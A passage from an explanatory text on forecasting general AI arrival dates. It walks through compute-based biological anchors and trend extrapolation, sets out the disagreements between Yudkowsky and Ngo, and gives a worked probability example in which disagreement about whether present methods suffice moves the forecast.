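3. Adjust for the fact that neural networks need more examples than people. One estimate of this type assumes 10^13 training steps of 10^16 operations each, or 10^29 operations in total.
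4. Project when developers will reach that number. If the largest training run uses 10^26 operations and the amount grows fourfold each year (invented figures), they will reach 10^29 in about five years.
5. Allow for better algorithms. If these also halve the requirement every year, the wait falls to about 3.3 years.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of anchor. Training runs have already passed 10^24 operations, the simple estimate for one human lifetime. Cotra estimated that the evolution of animal brains took about 10^41 operations in total. Reaching that figure would take another 25 years at the same rate of growth, and training runs would become unaffordable long before then unless chips became vastly cheaper. Forecasters therefore spread their probability over several anchors and get a wide range of dates. Cotra's median date was about 2050 in her 2020 forecast and about 2040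 two years later.

Yudkowsky objects that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that one reveals almost nothing about the other. He compares this to energy use, where a brain runs on about 20 watts, but anyone who knows how computer chips use electricity can see that this is no guide to an AI system's power consumption. He thinks anyone who knew how the first general AI will work would likewise abandon the comparison with the brain. He says he has specific ideas about what general AI will take beyond adding more layers to a network, but he won't publish them because he thinks they would be dangerous if they were right.

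Ngo replied that learning the details doesn't always favour Yudkowsky's conclusions. He had once been persuaded that AI would take off suddenly because humans did, by the standards of evolution. He became less convinced after looking into how the human takeoff happened, because he decided it was partly due to the arrival of culture, which AI systems have had from the start in the form of human writing.

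A defender of anchors could also say that the AI doesn't have to work like a brain. The brain shows that some amount of computation is enough for general reasoning, and the adjustments are based on how existing networks learn. This is a good reason not to ignore anchors completely, but it doesn't make them precise. The true requirement could be far below the estimate if researchers find a much better learning method. And if general reasoning needs a design that nobody has thought of, developers could reach 10^29 operations and still not have it.

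The other common method is *trend extrapolation*. Forecasters choose a measure of ability, see how fast it has grown and assume it will keep growing at that rate. Suppose AI systems can usually finish tasks that take a person two hours, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every six months. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or 80 times as long. Reaching that takes about 6.3 doublings, so the forecast is that AI systems will usually finish month-long tasks in a little over three years.

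Extending a trend can account for discoveries that the forecaster couldn't have predicted. If the trend covers ten years in which researchers introduced the transformer and then reasoning models, extending it assumes that similar discoveries will keep arriving at about the same rate. This is an advantage over methods that require a list of future inventions. But the forecaster has to choose what to measure, and rapid progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to tasks like managing a company.

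Yudkowsky argues against expecting smooth trends on the grounds that complicated systems often have thresholds. Humans passed one when they developed language and culture, and he expects AI to pass others that nobody has identified. Ngo replied that people will fill in for whatever AI can't yet do, so its effects should grow more gradually. A program that can do nine of the ten steps in a job is already useful if a person does the tenth. This is a good reason to expect smooth economic effects while people remain involved, but a weaker reason to expect abilities to grow smoothly, because a system that learns the tenth step may suddenly no longer need the person.

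Neither method removes the question of whether present methods are enough. It can still affect a forecast a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a forecaster thinks that there is a 70% chance that present methods suffice. If they do, she gives general AI a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date, and if they don't, she gives it 10%, since someone might find the missing method in time. Her overall probability is:

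0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

A colleague who accepts both conditional probabilities but thinks present methods have only a 40% chance of being enough would get 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. The table also includes a case in which both forecasters think researchers would find a missing method fairly quickly.

| Chance that present methods suffice | Total if a new method is unlikely in time (10%) | Total if a new method is fairly likely in time (40%) |
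|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% | 54% |
| 40% | 30% | 48% |

In the second case, the same disagreement about present methods changes the answer by only six percentage points. Two people can therefore disagree strongly about architecture and still give similar dates. For example, LeCun could be right that language models are a dead end, and general AI could still be close if his alternative works soon.

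In the same example, if the date passes and general AI hasn't arrived, the forecaster's confidence that present methods are enough should fall from 70% to about 51%. She originally gave a 55% chance that general AI wouldn't arrive by then. That included a 28% chance that present methods were enough but needed more time, and 28 is about 51% of 55.
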